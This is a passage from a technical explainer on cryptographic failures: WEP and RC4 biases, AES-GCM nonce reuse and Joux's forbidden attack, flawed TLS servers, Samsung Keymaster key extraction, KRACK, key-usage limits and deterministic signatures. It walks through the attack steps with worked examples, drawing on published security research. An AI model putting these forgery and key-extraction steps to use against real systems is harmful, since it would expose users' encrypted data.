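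By then criminals had probably used WEP's weakness against the retailer TJX. In January 2007 the company disclosed an intrusion affecting an estimated 45 million payment cards. TJX believed the intruder first got in through the wireless networks of two American stores, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention of Personal Information* (2007). The intrusion began in July 2005, when TJX still used WEP. In June 2003 the IEEE, the engineering body behind the standard, had recommended replacing WEP with WPA. TJX began the switch in October 2005 and finished it in January 2007.

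The Canadian investigators concluded only that weak encryption may have let the intruder in. They also blamed TJX for keeping too much data for too long and for poor monitoring, since the company noticed nothing until December 2006. TJX replied that it had switched from WEP earlier than most retailers, and the investigators agreed that few others had done so. No setting would have made WEP safe, so retailers had to replace it.

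### How far RC4 was at fault

WEP's short IV and its checksum would have made it insecure with any stream cipher. But attackers could recover the key partly because RC4's key scheduling stage didn't mix the IV and the secret thoroughly. Protocol designers could make up for this by putting the IV and secret key through a secure hash function and giving RC4 the result, as Fluhrer and colleagues advised. SSL, the protocol that protected web connections before TLS, already did something similar, so the attack didn't work there.

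TKIP, the first version of WPA, was a stopgap for WEP and kept RC4. It mixed a new key for each packet but set the key's first three bytes from a public packet counter. This was meant to avoid WEP's weak keys, for example by ensuring that the second byte was never 255. In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against WPA/TKIP*, Paterson, Poettering and Schuldt found that setting the bytes this way caused very large biases in the keystream, with some byte values appearing more often than they should. Vanhoef and Piessens (2015), in *All Your Biases Belong to Us*, used such biases to decrypt a packet within an hour. From that packet they could compute the key for TKIP's new integrity check and use it to forge other packets.

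TLS generated RC4 keys with a hash function, which made them effectively random and unrelated, and each record had a proper MAC. After researchers found attacks on another TLS encryption method, many experts for a time recommended RC4 instead, and by 2013 it protected about half of TLS traffic, according to *On the Security of RC4 in TLS and WPA* (AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2013).

RC4's keystream is biased even when the keys are random. The second byte, for instance, is 0 for about 1 in 128 keys instead of 1 in 256. XORing with 0 changes nothing, so if a program encrypts the same byte in that position under many different keys, the most common ciphertext byte is the plaintext byte. AlFardan and colleagues measured the smaller biases at all of the first 256 positions. With 2^26 (about 67 million) connections, they could recover each of the first 40 bytes of a repeated message more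 than half the time.

RC4's users could have blocked this attack by throwing away the start of the keystream, as Fluhrer and colleagues had recommended in 2001. TLS never did this, and it wouldn't have been enough, because AlFardan and colleagues had a second attack that used biases in neighbouring bytes throughout the keystream. That attack recovered a 16-byte login cookie from about 14 billion encryptions, or some 2,000 hours of traffic.

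In February 2015 the internet's standards body banned RC4 from every version of TLS. The document setting out the ban, *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015), described attacks on the cipher as on the verge of being practical. That August, Vanhoef and Piessens made them practical by recovering cookies with a 94% success rate from 1.2 billion encryptions, which they could make a victim's browser produce in 75 hours. An estimated 30% of TLS connections still used RC4 at the time. The failure this time was in the algorithm itself, and it came 14 years after an evening of eavesdropping was enough to break RC4 as used in WEP.

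## Repeated nonces in AES-GCM

Böck, Zauner and colleagues (2016) write in *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries* that attacks on CBC, a TLS encryption method, had led experts to recommend RC4 instead, so the ban on RC4 left AES-GCM as the only widely available choice. Unlike WEP, AES-GCM has a proper authentication tag. But a single repeated nonce can expose the XOR of two messages and the secret value used to compute the tags. An attacker who has that secret value can forge messages for as long as the key stays in use.

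### How AES-GCM works

AES is a block cipher. Under a given key, it turns any block of 128 bits into another block that looks random. AES-GCM doesn't put the message itself through AES. It encrypts a series of counter blocks, each consisting of the 96-bit nonce N followed by a 32-bit counter, and uses the results as a keystream. The counter value 1 is set aside for the tag, so the message blocks P₁, P₂ and so on start at 2:

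C₁ = P₁ ⊕ AES(N, 2), C₂ = P₂ ⊕ AES(N, 3), …

This part is called counter mode. For the tag, AES-GCM first encrypts a block of 128 zeros to get a secret value H, which depends only on the key and so stays the same for every message. It then treats each block as an element of a finite field, a number system with a limited number of elements (here 2^128) in which the usual rules of arithmetic hold. Adding two elements means XORing them, so any element plus itself is zero, and subtraction is the same as addition. For a message of n ciphertext blocks without associated data, the tag is

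T = C₁·H^(n+1) + C₂·H^n + … + Cₙ·H² + L·H + E

L is a block that encodes the message length, and E is a mask equal to AES(N, 1). Associated data adds terms with higher powers of H.

An eavesdropper knows everything in this equation except H and the mask E. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so the mask hides H much as the random k hides the private key in an ECDSA signature.

### The forbidden attack

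Suppose the sender encrypts two one-block messages with the same key and nonce. The mask depends only on the key and the nonce, so it is the same both times:

T = C·H² + L·H + E and T′ = C′·H² + L′·H + E

Adding the two equations cancels the mask:

T + T′ = (C + C′)·H² + (L + L′)·H

Only H is now unknown. If the messages are equally long, L and L′ cancel as well, which leaves H² = (T + T′)/(C + C′). Every element of this field has exactly one square root, so the attacker gets H.

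A field of 16 elements is small enough to work through by hand. Each element is four bits, read as a polynomial in x, so that 1011 stands for x³ + x + 1. Multiplication works as for ordinary polynomials, except that 1 + 1 = 0 and x⁴ is replaced by x + 1. Suppose an eavesdropper sees the ciphertexts 1001 and 1011 with the tags 1101 and 0011, both sent with the same nonce. The ciphertexts differ by 0010, or x, and the tags by 1110, or x³ + x² + x. Dividing the second by the first gives

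H² = x² + x + 1

The square root is x² + x, because (x² + x)² = x⁴ + x² = x² + x + 1. So H is 0110.

The attacker can now forge a ciphertext by flipping the last bit of the first one, which turns 1001 into 1000. This adds 1 to C and therefore adds 1·H², or 0111, to the tag, which becomes 1101 ⊕ 0111 = 1010. The receiver will accept 1000 with the tag 1010 as genuine, although the attacker never learned the mask.

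With longer messages, the sum of the two tag equations is a polynomial of higher degree, and H is one of its roots. Standard algorithms find the roots quickly. The polynomial can have as many roots as its degree, but Böck and colleagues note that it usually has few. A second repeated nonce gives another polynomial, and H must be a root of both.

H is the same for every message under the key, including those whose nonces never repeated, so the attacker can flip chosen bits in any of them and correct the tag. If the attacker also knows a message's plaintext, they can compute its keystream and replace the plaintext with their own text, up to the same length.

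The attacker still doesn't have the AES key. H is the encryption of a block of zeros, and AES is designed to keep its key secret even from someone who has seen many blocks both before and after encryption. So the attacker can't read messages whose nonces never repeated, and can't forge a message under a nonce the sender hasn't used, because they don't know the mask for that nonce.

The cryptographer Antoine Joux described this attack in a public comment on the April 2006 draft of the GCM standard from NIST, the US standards agency. He called it the "forbidden attack" because it relies on repeated nonces, which cryptanalysts normally rule out, as Rogaway's definition does. A mailing-list post by Sommerfeld quotes Joux's conclusion that GCM "excessively relies on the hypothesis that IVs are never repeating". NIST published the standard in November 2007 despite Joux's criticism.

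### Servers that repeated nonces

In TLS 1.2, four bytes of the nonce come from the handshake at the start of a connection and then stay fixed. The sender picks the other eight bytes for each record, a chunk of up to 16 kilobytes, and transmits them unencrypted. *AES Galois Counter Mode (GCM) Cipher Suites for TLS* (Salowey, Choudhury and McGrew, 2008), an IETF standard, requires the eight bytes to be different every time and lets the sender use the record's sequence number. It doesn't require this or any other method, so each developer had to choose one.

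The eight bytes are public, so anyone who connects to a server can check them. On 31 December 2015, Böck and colleagues began scanning the internet for addresses that answered on the standard port for secure web connections, and found 48,406,453. In January 2016 they connected to these addresses twice, collecting first 10 and then 100 nonces from each. They found 184 devices that repeated a nonce, or about one for every 263,000 addresses. They would have missed any device that started repeating nonces only after its hundredth record.

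| Devices | Nonces they sent |
|---|---|
| 84 | A random value once, then zero every time |
| 66 | 0100000003001741 twice, then a counter with a random start |
| 23 | Zero every time |
| 4 | Another fixed value twice, then a counter with a random start |

These patterns cover 177 of the 184 devices, and Böck and colleagues concluded that at least four different faulty programs were responsible. The devices served several web pages of the credit card company Visa, as well as the Polish banking association and the German stock exchange.

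Böck and colleagues also wrote a working attack on web browsing. The attacker needs control of the victim's local network and gets the victim's browser to load a page that keeps sending requests to the vulnerable site. The attacker records the site's replies until a nonce repeats, then computes H. The page then sends the browser to a part of the site that is the same for every visitor. The attacker intercepts the site's reply, XORs the known contents out of the ciphertext and malicious contents in, and corrects the tag. The browser accepts the result as genuine. If one repeat leaves several candidates for H, the attacker can guess, since a wrong guess only makes the browser open a new connection.

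The value 0100000003001741 looked like data left over in memory, and Böck and colleagues found a plausible explanation in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. OpenSSL picks a random first nonce and counts up from there. One of its functions requests eight bytes from the random number generator and returns an error code if the generator fails. Until February 2015, the code that called this function didn't check for the error, so after a failure OpenSSL would have used whatever bytes were already in memory.

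To test this, Böck and colleagues built a version of OpenSSL whose random number generator always failed on these requests. This version sent 010000a60000012c, which looks similar, but they couldn't complete a connection to it, whereas the real devices worked normally. The explanation therefore remains a suspicion, though it fits what they learned about the devices. One owner mentioned a modified copy of OpenSSL, and some of the devices were Radware load balancers (machines that spread traffic over several servers) with code or hardware from the chip maker Cavium. The unmodified OpenSSL of 2016 and four other libraries they checked all used counters correctly.

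Most owners of affected devices never replied, but Radware fixed its load balancers and published an advisory. One of the researchers also got the TLS rules corrected. The original text said that the method for building the nonce "is designed to prevent counter reuse". An erratum by Zauner (2016) in *RFC Errata* says instead that it does not prevent implementers from reusing a nonce. The IETF verified the erratum that November.

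The US National Security Agency mentioned the Visa case five years later in its suggestions to NIST on the GCM standard. The agency wrote, in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021), that a repeated nonce lets an adversary "learn the key", which is true of the authentication key H but not of the AES key. NIST has since decided to revise the standard, and Mattsson's *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* lists clearer guidance on constructing nonces among the proposed changes.

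### Random nonces that are too short

A much larger group, about 70,000 servers, seemed to pick the eight bytes at random. A random choice among 2^64 values is safe for a while, but the chance of a repeat grows with the square of the number of records, as it did with WEP's 24-bit IVs. Böck and colleagues calculated the chance of at least one repeat. The last column below adds the amount of data if every record is full:

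| Records under one key | Chance of a repeat | Data in full records |
|---|---|---|
| 2^28 (268 million) | 0.2% | 4 terabytes |
| 2^30 (1.1 billion) | 3% | 18 terabytes |
| 2^31 (2.1 billion) | 12% | 35 terabytes |
| 2^32 (4.3 billion) | 39% | 70 terabytes |
| 2^33 (8.6 billion) | 86% | 141 terabytes |

Few web connections carry anything like this much, and most servers limit the number of requests on one connection. Böck and colleagues considered an attack on these servers unlikely, though a virtual private network might keep one connection open for long enough. A counter costs nothing and can't repeat before 2^64 records, so there was no good reason to take even a small risk. (Applications that pick all 96 bits at random can send far more messages, but they have a limit too.)

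The finding was a surprise because Google's Adam Langley had already scanned the 200,000 most popular websites for this mistake and found none that used random values. Böck and Zauner, in *GCM nonce reuse bugs as an example of easy to misuse crypto*, quote a blog post in which Langley called a counter "the only safe implementation". The wider scan reached many lesser-known products. The largest group that Böck and colleagues could identify was 19,120 devices from Sangfor, a Chinese maker of network equipment, which never replied to them. Another group was about 7,700 installations of IBM's Lotus Domino server. IBM confirmed the problem and issued an update, as did A10, another maker of load balancers.

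A further 9,633 servers reported running one version of Microsoft's web server. Microsoft replied that all versions of its TLS software use a counter. A load balancer or firewall in front of these servers was probably handling the encryption. If so, their operators could have been exposed even if the server software was sound.

Many devices from the security company Check Point sent nonces that looked random, but the company explained that it generated them with a shift register, a simple circuit or program that steps through all 2^64 − 1 nonzero values before repeating any. This is as safe as a counter, and Böck and colleagues took these devices off their list.

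### Samsung's key storage

Samsung let the software requesting encryption choose the nonce. Its phones protect apps' cryptographic keys in a part of the processor that runs separately from Android, which is supposed to keep them safe even if an attacker takes complete control of Android. A program in the protected part, called Keymaster, encrypts each app's key with AES-GCM so that only Keymaster can decrypt it, then passes the encrypted key to Android for storage.

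Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022), in *Trust Dies in Darkness*, worked out Samsung's undocumented design from its compiled code. On the Galaxy S9, Keymaster encrypted all of an app's keys under the same wrapping key, and it accepted an IV from the caller. An attacker who controls Android can exploit this in three steps:

1. Take the stored ciphertext of the unknown key K and read its IV, which is stored unencrypted.
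2. Ask Keymaster to import a key K′ of the attacker's own, at least as long as K, for the same app and with the same IV.
3. XOR the two ciphertexts with K′.

Both ciphertexts use the same keystream S, so XORing them with each other and with K′ gives (K ⊕ S) ⊕ (K′ ⊕ S) ⊕ K′ = K. The attacker doesn't need H, because this is again a two-time pad, and the attacker chose one of the two messages.

The older Galaxy S8 also encrypted an app's keys under one wrapping key, but it was safe because it ignored any IV from the caller. Samsung introduced the flaw with a code change in the S9. From the S10 onwards, Keymaster mixed a new random value into each wrapping key, which made a repeated IV harmless. But Keymaster still contained the code for the S8's format, apparently unused, and a caller could request that format. Shakevsky and colleagues did so and extracted new keys from the S10 and S21 as well,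 though not keys stored before the attacker took over the phone.

An attacker with an extracted key can log in to a website from another device as the phone's owner, without the fingerprint or passcode that Keymaster normally requires. Shakevsky and colleagues demonstrated this with a sample login app and estimated that the flaws affected about 100 million phones. Samsung patched the S9 in August 2021 by removing the option to set an IV, and removed the old format from later models that October.

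McGrew's interface makes the caller responsible for unique nonces, which is reasonable if the caller wants the encryption to work. Keymaster is meant to protect keys from a caller who may be hostile, so it couldn't safely leave the nonce to the caller. Shakevsky and colleagues recommend that it always generate the nonce itself. They also question the choice of AES-GCM, since its speed hardly matters for encrypting a short key, and suggest AES-GCM-SIV, a variant that tolerates repeated nonces.

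### KRACK

Devices that follow a standard exactly can still repeat nonces. Devices using WPA2, a Wi-Fi encryption standard, number the packets they send and use each packet's number as the nonce. In 2017, the key reinstallation attack (KRACK) made WPA2 devices restart the count and so reuse nonces.

When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. After the third message, the device installs the key, sets its packet number to the starting value and replies. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point sends the third message again if it doesn't receive the reply. The standard let the device respond by installing the same key a second time, which reset the packet number. An attacker within radio range could cause this by blocking the reply, and could then collect packets encrypted with the same keystream. Interference could also cause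 the reset by accident.

The damage depended on the encryption algorithm. Most networks used one based on AES-CCM, where the attacker could decrypt packets and replay old ones but couldn't forge new ones. With GCMP, a newer option based on AES-GCM, the attacker could recover H and, because GCMP uses the same H in both directions, forge packets both to and from the device. The attack was worse on many Android and Linux devices. Their software erased the key from memory after first installing it, as the standard suggested, and then installed an all-zero key in its place, so anyone could decrypt the traffic.

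Cryptographers had proved both the four-message exchange and the CCM-based encryption secure. The proofs were correct, and KRACK didn't reveal the agreed key. But the proof for the exchange covered only the secrecy of the key and the identity of the two sides, and the one for the encryption assumed that nonces never repeat. Nobody had modelled the step in between, when a device installs the key, and the flaw went unnoticed for more than a decade. Manufacturers fixed it with a simple software change that made devices install each key only once, and updated devices still worked with old ones.

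### Cases from 2026

Ten years after the 2016 scan, developers were still making the mistakes it found. In August 2026 the company wolfSSL disclosed that its product wolfEngine, which lets OpenSSL use wolfSSL's cryptography, had picked the eight-byte part of the nonce only once per connection. According to wolfSSL's *CVE-2026-81020* (2026), every version before 1.4.1 therefore encrypted all the AES-GCM records in a TLS 1.2 connection under one nonce. OSV's *CVE-2026-81019* (2026) describes the same fault in a sister product, wolfProvider. TLS 1.3 connections were safe in wolfEngine because that version of the protocol fixes how both sides compute the nonce.

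For customers who couldn't update immediately, wolfSSL suggested switching to TLS 1.3 or AES-CCM. However, OSV's *CVE-2026-81341* reports that wolfEngine's AES-CCM code read its nonce from the wrong place in memory and used the same nonce for every record. Customers who switched to AES-CCM may therefore still have had repeated nonces.

A similar flaw had appeared that spring in wolfSSL's main library, affecting connections that use GCM with the cipher ARIA instead of AES. NVD's *CVE-2026-5446 Detail* explains that the encryption function took its nonce from the caller, which set part of the nonce to zero at the start and never increased that part. The flaw affected only customers who had turned on an option for South Korean regulations. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found it by analysing the source code without running it, according to Anthropic's *ARIA-GCM Nonce Reuse in TLS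 1.2 Record Encryption in wolfSSL*. The fix advances the nonce after each record.

RustSec's *Low-level GCM ignores the operation nonce* reports that versions of the Rust library dcrypt-algorithms before 2.0.0 required a nonce for each encryption but ignored it, and used the one that the caller had supplied when setting up the cipher. Callers could therefore repeat a nonce even if they supplied a new one each time. This was a bug in the library, not misuse by its callers, but it exposed messages just as much as misuse would have.

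Such reports are fairly rare. In July 2026, the GCVE vulnerability database listed 78 flaws under *Reusing a Nonce, Key Pair in Encryption*, which covers all algorithms. That is certainly an undercount, since it leaves out flaws that are undiscovered or filed under another heading. For example, wolfEngine had repeated its nonce since its first release.

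## How much data one key may protect, and whether systems stop in time

Even a sender who never repeats a nonce can't use one AES-GCM key forever. Every encrypted block gives an attacker a little more information, so standards limit how much data one key may protect, and the sender has to replace the key, or rekey, before reaching that limit. Unlike repeating a nonce, which can be disastrous even once, slightly exceeding the limit makes the key only slightly weaker.

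### Why a key wears out

AES is reversible, so two different input blocks never produce the same output under one key. AES-GCM gives AES a new counter block each time, so its keystream never repeats a 128-bit block. A random keystream would occasionally repeat a block by chance, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

A toy cipher with 3-bit blocks has only eight possible keystream blocks. An attacker knows the first four plaintext blocks of a message, perhaps because they are a standard header, and XORs them with the ciphertext to get the keystream blocks 101, 010, 011 and 000. The fifth ciphertext block is 110, and the attacker knows that it encrypts either 100 for "yes" or 001 for "no". "Yes" would need the keystream block 110 ⊕ 100 = 010, which the cipher has already used and cannot repeat, so the answer must be "no". With a one-time pad, 010 could have repeated, and the attacker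 would have learned nothing about the answer.

AES has 2^128 possible blocks, so a real attacker can almost never rule anything out this way. For s blocks of data in q messages, Günther gives this upper bound on the attacker's advantage against confidentiality:

(s + q + 1)² / 2^129

AES-GCM runs AES once per plaintext block, once per message for the tag's mask, and once for H, producing s + q + 1 outputs. (Günther also counts associated data in s, although AES never encrypts it, which makes the count conservative.) By the same reasoning as for WEP's IVs, x random blocks would contain a repeat with probability about x²/2^129. Ten times as much data therefore gives the attacker up to 100 times the advantage.

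In Günther's example, messages are at most 2^7 blocks long, or 2 kilobytes, which is enough for a typical internet packet. The target is an advantage of at most 2^-50, or about one in a million billion. Solving the bound for q gives

q ≤ (√(2^-50) × √(2^129) − 1) / (2^7 + 1) ≈ 2^39.5 / 129 ≈ 2^32.5

This is about 6 billion messages, or 12 terabytes.

The guidance, which will be advice rather than a standard, is still a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the IETF. The latest revision of Günther's document is dated 3 September 2026, and in late November it was waiting for the IRTF's chair.

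### Why the published limits differ

TLS 1.3 allows 2^24.5 full-size records under one key, and QUIC, a newer transport protocol that uses the TLS 1.3 handshake, allows 2^23 packets. These limits look far stricter than 2^32.5, but they assume larger messages:

| Limit for AES-GCM | Assumed message size | Target | Messages per key | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Günther's example | 2 kilobytes | 2^-50 | 2^32.5 (6 billion) | 12 terabytes |
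| TLS 1.3 | 16 kilobytes | 2^-60 | 2^24.5 (24 million) | 0.39 terabytes |
| QUIC | 64 kilobytes | 2^-57 | 2^23 (8.4 million) | 0.55 terabytes |

The TLS figure comes from *Limits on Authenticated Encryption Use in TLS*, which Luykx and Paterson wrote while the IETF was debating whether TLS 1.3 needed a way to change keys. They used the same formula as Günther, but with a target 2^10 times stricter. Because the formula squares the amount of data, the stricter target reduces the data allowed by a factor of 2^5, or 32. QUIC's target is eight times as lenient as theirs, but its designers used a bound four times as high, so QUIC allows √2 times as much data as TLS.

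QUIC limits the number of packets one key may protect, and sets that limit as if every packet were the maximum size. A sender using ordinary 1,500-byte packets therefore reaches it after only 13 gigabytes. The QUIC standard lets a sender whose packets never exceed 2 kilobytes use a limit of 2^28 packets instead.

All these limits leave a wide margin. By Luykx and Paterson's figures, a TLS key would have to protect 12,738 terabytes before the bound reached 2^-30, or one in a billion. A connection running at a constant 10 gigabits per second passes the official limit in about five minutes but would take nearly four months to send that much. The margin comes from AES's 128-bit blocks. Overuse would matter much sooner with an older cipher such as DES, which has 64-bit blocks, because a random keystream would have an even chance of repeating a block within about 40 gigabytes.

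Senders who pick nonces at random have a separate limit, which guards against accidental repeats. With Q random 96-bit nonces, the chance of a repeat is about Q²/2^97. NIST's GCM standard caps this chance at 2^-32, about one in 4 billion. That would allow 2^32.5 messages, which the standard rounds down to 2^32.

This matches Günther's example only by coincidence. The random-nonce limit is the same for short and long messages, and NIST's target is 2^18 times as lenient. With a target of 2^-50, random nonces would allow only 2^23.5 messages, or about 12 million. Bad luck also does more harm here, because a repeated nonce makes the forbidden attack possible. NIST reports that participants at two of its workshops called the limit a significant problem, because busy applications may have to rekey often.

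The limit on the length of one message is easy to confuse with the limit on how much data one key may protect. *Securing the Long Haul* (Rosomakho, 2025), a conference talk about long-lived connections, lists NIST's limit for AES-GCM as 2^32 blocks, or 64 gibibytes. That is roughly the longest message a 32-bit block counter allows, and a key may protect many such messages.

### What rekeying gains

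Rekeying helps because each key's risk grows with the square of the number of messages it protects, while the total risk is only the sum of the risks for each key. If a sender splits N messages evenly among k keys, the total risk is proportional to k × (N/k)², or N²/k, instead of N².

An attacker who can choose among many keys has more chances to succeed, so Günther advises against applying the single-key limits separately to each key in systems that rekey. The bound across all keys is (q + v)·L·B/2^127, where v is the number of attempted forgeries, L is the maximum message length in blocks, and B is the most blocks any one key encrypts. This bound assumes that the nonces include a secret random offset, as in TLS 1.3 and QUIC.

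Suppose a system changes keys every 2^20 messages, or about a million, and each message has 2^7 blocks. Then B is 2^27, and a target of 2^-50 gives

q + v ≤ 2^-50 × 2^127 / (2^7 × 2^27) = 2^43

Splitting this equally between messages and attempted forgeries allows 2^42 (about 4.4 trillion) messages, over 700 times as many as with a single key.

ChaCha20-Poly1305, the main alternative to AES-GCM in TLS, hardly needs rekeying for this reason. Its keystream comes from a function that isn't reversible, so blocks can repeat by chance, as in a random keystream. Günther's single-key bound on the confidentiality advantage is therefore zero, apart from any weakness in ChaCha20 itself. In TLS, the 64-bit record counter would run out before the algorithm reached a safety limit.

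ChaCha20-Poly1305 tolerates fewer forgery attempts than AES-GCM, 2^46 compared with 2^64 in Günther's example. This makes no difference over an ordinary TLS connection, because the receiver closes the connection after one bad record. QUIC ignores bad packets and keeps the connection open, so its standard also requires the receiver to count them and to close the connection after 2^36 with ChaCha20-Poly1305 or 2^52 with AES-GCM.

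### Who does the counting

QUIC's standard also requires each side to count the packets it encrypts with each key and change keys before exceeding the limit. To change keys, the sender computes the next key from the current secret with a one-way function and flips one bit in the packet header. The receiver updates its own keys when it sees that the bit has changed. If the two sides can't change keys, they must stop using the connection.

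TLS 1.3 has a similar mechanism, in which the sender announces a new key with a KeyUpdate message. The original specification only recommended rekeying before the limit. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), which replaced it in July 2026, requires the sender either to rekey or to close the connection. But it advises receivers not to enforce the limit, because later research may change the number. A receiver that follows this advice will not stop a sender that fails to rekey. NIST (2026) plans to update its TLS guidelines to match the revision.

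Some software does the counting itself. *Bringing wolfSSL in line with RFC 9846* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) reports that the library wolfSSL already changed keys at the limit before the revision, but handled one case badly. A returning client can send "early data" before the connection is fully set up, and TLS can't change keys at that stage. At the limit wolfSSL tried to do so anyway, and it now refuses to send more early data instead. The source code of rustls, a TLS library written in Rust, contains a flag for a pending key refresh (Docs.rs). A patch for the virtual private network (VPN) software OpenVPN, *Trigger renegotiation of data key if getting close to the AEAD usage*, counts encrypted blocks and negotiates a new key after roughly 2^28 to 2^31 packets, depending on their size.

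Automatic rekeying can go wrong too. According to an unresolved bug report for OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, when the other side has sent too much data under one key, OpenJDK correctly asks it to rekey but then repeats the request after every further record. A web server sending a large file may not read any of these requests until it has finished. They pile up, and the server may then drop the connection as a suspected attack, or the two sides may wait for each other forever.

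Other libraries leave rekeying to the developers who use them. Preuß Mattsson wrote on the TLS working group's mailing list that OpenSSL leaves compliance with the limit entirely to the application, which he called "poor security design". He wants the protocol software to enforce limits on both data and time. According to Rosomakho, most TLS and QUIC libraries rely on the application to start a key update, and some provide no function for doing so. His slides don't list these libraries or include the number he checked, so "most" is hard to verify.

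If he is right, a QUIC application can break a strict rule that its developers have never heard of. Web connections usually end long before they reach a limit, but Rosomakho points out that VPN connections can last for weeks and carry terabytes, well beyond TLS's limit of 0.39 terabytes.

Still, the lack of rekeying mechanisms is better documented than any real attacks resulting from it. Neither Preuß Mattsson nor Rosomakho describes anyone losing data because an AES-GCM key had protected too much. This isn't surprising, given the margins in Luykx and Paterson's figures. Leaving applications to enforce the limit is bad design, but it's far less urgent than a repeated nonce or a skipped certificate check.

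SSH and the VPN protocol WireGuard rekey much more often than these limits require. SSH's specification recommends a new key after one gibibyte or one hour, whichever comes first, and Rosomakho says implementations generally follow it. WireGuard rekeys every two minutes, although its cipher, ChaCha20-Poly1305, has no practical limit on how much data one key may encrypt.

Frequent rekeying can also limit the damage from a stolen key. SSH and WireGuard run a new key exchange for each new key, so an attacker who copies one key from a computer's memory can read only the traffic that key protects. TLS's KeyUpdate doesn't provide this protection, because anyone who steals the current secret can compute all the later ones. The IETF draft *Extended Key Update for TLS* (2025) would add a fresh key exchange.

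### Kubernetes and Gardener

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, can encrypt the passwords and other secrets in its database using AES-GCM with random nonces. Its manual page *Encrypting Confidential Data at Rest* says that operators must change the key every 200,000 writes, and advises against AES-GCM unless they have automated the key changes.

Changing the key by hand is tedious. The operator generates a new key, adds it to the configuration of every control server, restarts those servers, backs up the key, and then moves it to the top of the key list so that it encrypts new data. At one write per second, the operator would have to do this every 2.3 days.

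The limit of 200,000 writes is also extremely cautious. At that point, the chance of a repeated nonce is 200,000²/2^97, or about one in 4 billion billion. NIST's limit is over 21,000 times higher, and a cluster (a group of servers that Kubernetes manages together) would take 136 years to reach it at one write per second. An operator who misses the deadline by a few months is in little danger, but may conclude that such limits can be ignored.

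Gardener's *ETCD Encryption Config*, from the documentation of a system that manages Kubernetes clusters, cites NIST's limit of 2^32 encryptions and requires automatic key rotation for anyone who chooses AES-GCM. New clusters change keys every 28 days by default, and operators can extend this to at most 90 days. Gardener doesn't count writes, but a cluster would have to average more than 550 encrypted writes per second for 90 days to reach NIST's limit. At one write per second, a 28-day key protects about 12 times as many writes as the Kubernetes manual allows, but Gardener's rule is still safer in practice because nobody has to remember to change the key.

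Kubernetes has since added an option that makes counting unnecessary. With version 2 of its key management service, Kubernetes derives a new key from a secret seed for every encryption, so each data key protects only one write.

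## Encryption and signatures designed to survive misuse

Kubernetes no longer needs to count writes because it derives a new key for each one. Other designers have also removed conditions instead of relying on developers to meet them, both for nonces and for the secret numbers used in signatures. When a condition can't be removed, a design can reduce the damage from breaking it or make it much harder to break by accident.

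### Nonces from the record number

In TLS 1.2, developers chose how to fill eight bytes of the nonce, and some developers repeated them. TLS 1.3 specifies how to compute the whole nonce. During the handshake, the two sides derive a secret 96-bit IV along with each key. The sender numbers its records, starting from zero whenever the key changes. It pads each record number with zeros to 96 bits and XORs it with the IV to get the nonce. XORing different numbers with the same IV gives different results, so no nonce repeats under the same key. With an 8-bit IV of 1011 0110, for example, records 0, 1 and 2 would have the nonces 1011 0110, 1011 0111 and 1011 0100.

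In TLS 1.3, the sender doesn't transmit the nonce. The receiver works it out from its own count of records, so if a faulty program used one nonce for every record, the receiver would reject all but one of them. Developers will find this fault as soon as they test their program against somebody else's, whereas in TLS 1.2 it goes unnoticed.

### Signatures that need no random number

An ECDSA signer can calculate k instead of drawing it at random. Pornin (2013), in *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, set out the usual method, RFC 6979, which PuTTY adopted after its nine-bit bias came to light. It uses HMAC, a MAC built from a hash function, to mix the private key d with the message. With the hash function SHA-256, the signer does the following:

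1. Hash the message to get z.
2. Set V to 32 bytes of value 1, and an HMAC key K to 32 bytes of value 0.
3. Replace K with the HMAC, under the old K, of V, a zero byte, d and z. Then replace V with the HMAC of V under the new K.
4. Repeat step 3 with a byte of value 1 in place of the zero byte.
5. Keep replacing V with its HMAC, and string the results together until they have at least as many bits as n. The leading bits are a candidate for k.
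6. Use the candidate if it lies between 1 and n − 1. Otherwise update K and V and produce another.

PuTTY's old code had only 512 bits for a 521-bit number. Step 5 would have run HMAC a second time to get the rest.

Step 6 prevents a subtler bias. If n is 23, a five-bit candidate can be anything from 0 to 31. Taking the remainder after division by 23 would turn 23 to 31 into 0 to 8, so those nine values would come up twice as often as the others. Pornin's worked example, which signs the word "sample" on a 163-bit curve, rejects two candidates before accepting the third. This is not unusual, because n on that curve is only just over half of 2^163.

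Two different messages now get unrelated values of k. Signing the same message twice gives the same k, but also the same signature, so an attacker learns nothing from the second one. Verifiers can't tell how k was chosen, so they need no changes.

Deterministic signatures are also easier to test. No test can reliably show that a random k was random enough, but developers can compare a calculated k with the correct values that Pornin published. The signer still needs good randomness to create d, so deterministic signing wouldn't have helped Coldcard's customers. For smartcards, Pornin suggests generating d at the factory.

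EdDSA, a newer signature scheme whose best-known version is Ed25519, makes the calculation part of its definition. Write B for the starting point on the curve, ℓ for the number that plays the role of n, and H for a hash function with a 512-bit output:

1. Hash the secret key and split the result in two. The first half, with a few bits fixed, is the private number a, and the public key is A = aB. The second half, p, serves only to derive r.
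2. Compute r = H(p, M) mod ℓ for the message M.
3. Compute the point R = rB.
4. Compute h = H(R, A, M) and S = r + h·a mod ℓ.

The signature is (R, S), and the verifier checks that SB = R + hA. Here the signer can safely take a remainder in step 2, because a 512-bit number is so much longer than the 253-bit ℓ that the bias is negligible.

Repeating r for two messages would still expose the key, since S₁ − S₂ = (h₁ − h₂)·a. A verifier can't check how the signer obtained r, so a library that used a constant r would produce valid signatures, as Sony's code did. But only the people who write signing libraries can now make this mistake, because the much larger number of developers who call those libraries don't have to supply a random number.

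### Induced faults and hedged signatures

Removing the randomness made another attack easier. Someone with access to a device can disturb it, for instance with a brief drop in voltage, so that it makes an error in a calculation. Suppose a device signs the same message twice with EdDSA, and the attacker causes an error in R the second time. The number r is the same in both signatures, but the wrong point R′ goes into the hash and produces a different value h′:

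S = r + h·a and S′ = r + h′·a, so a = (S′ − S)/(h′ − h)

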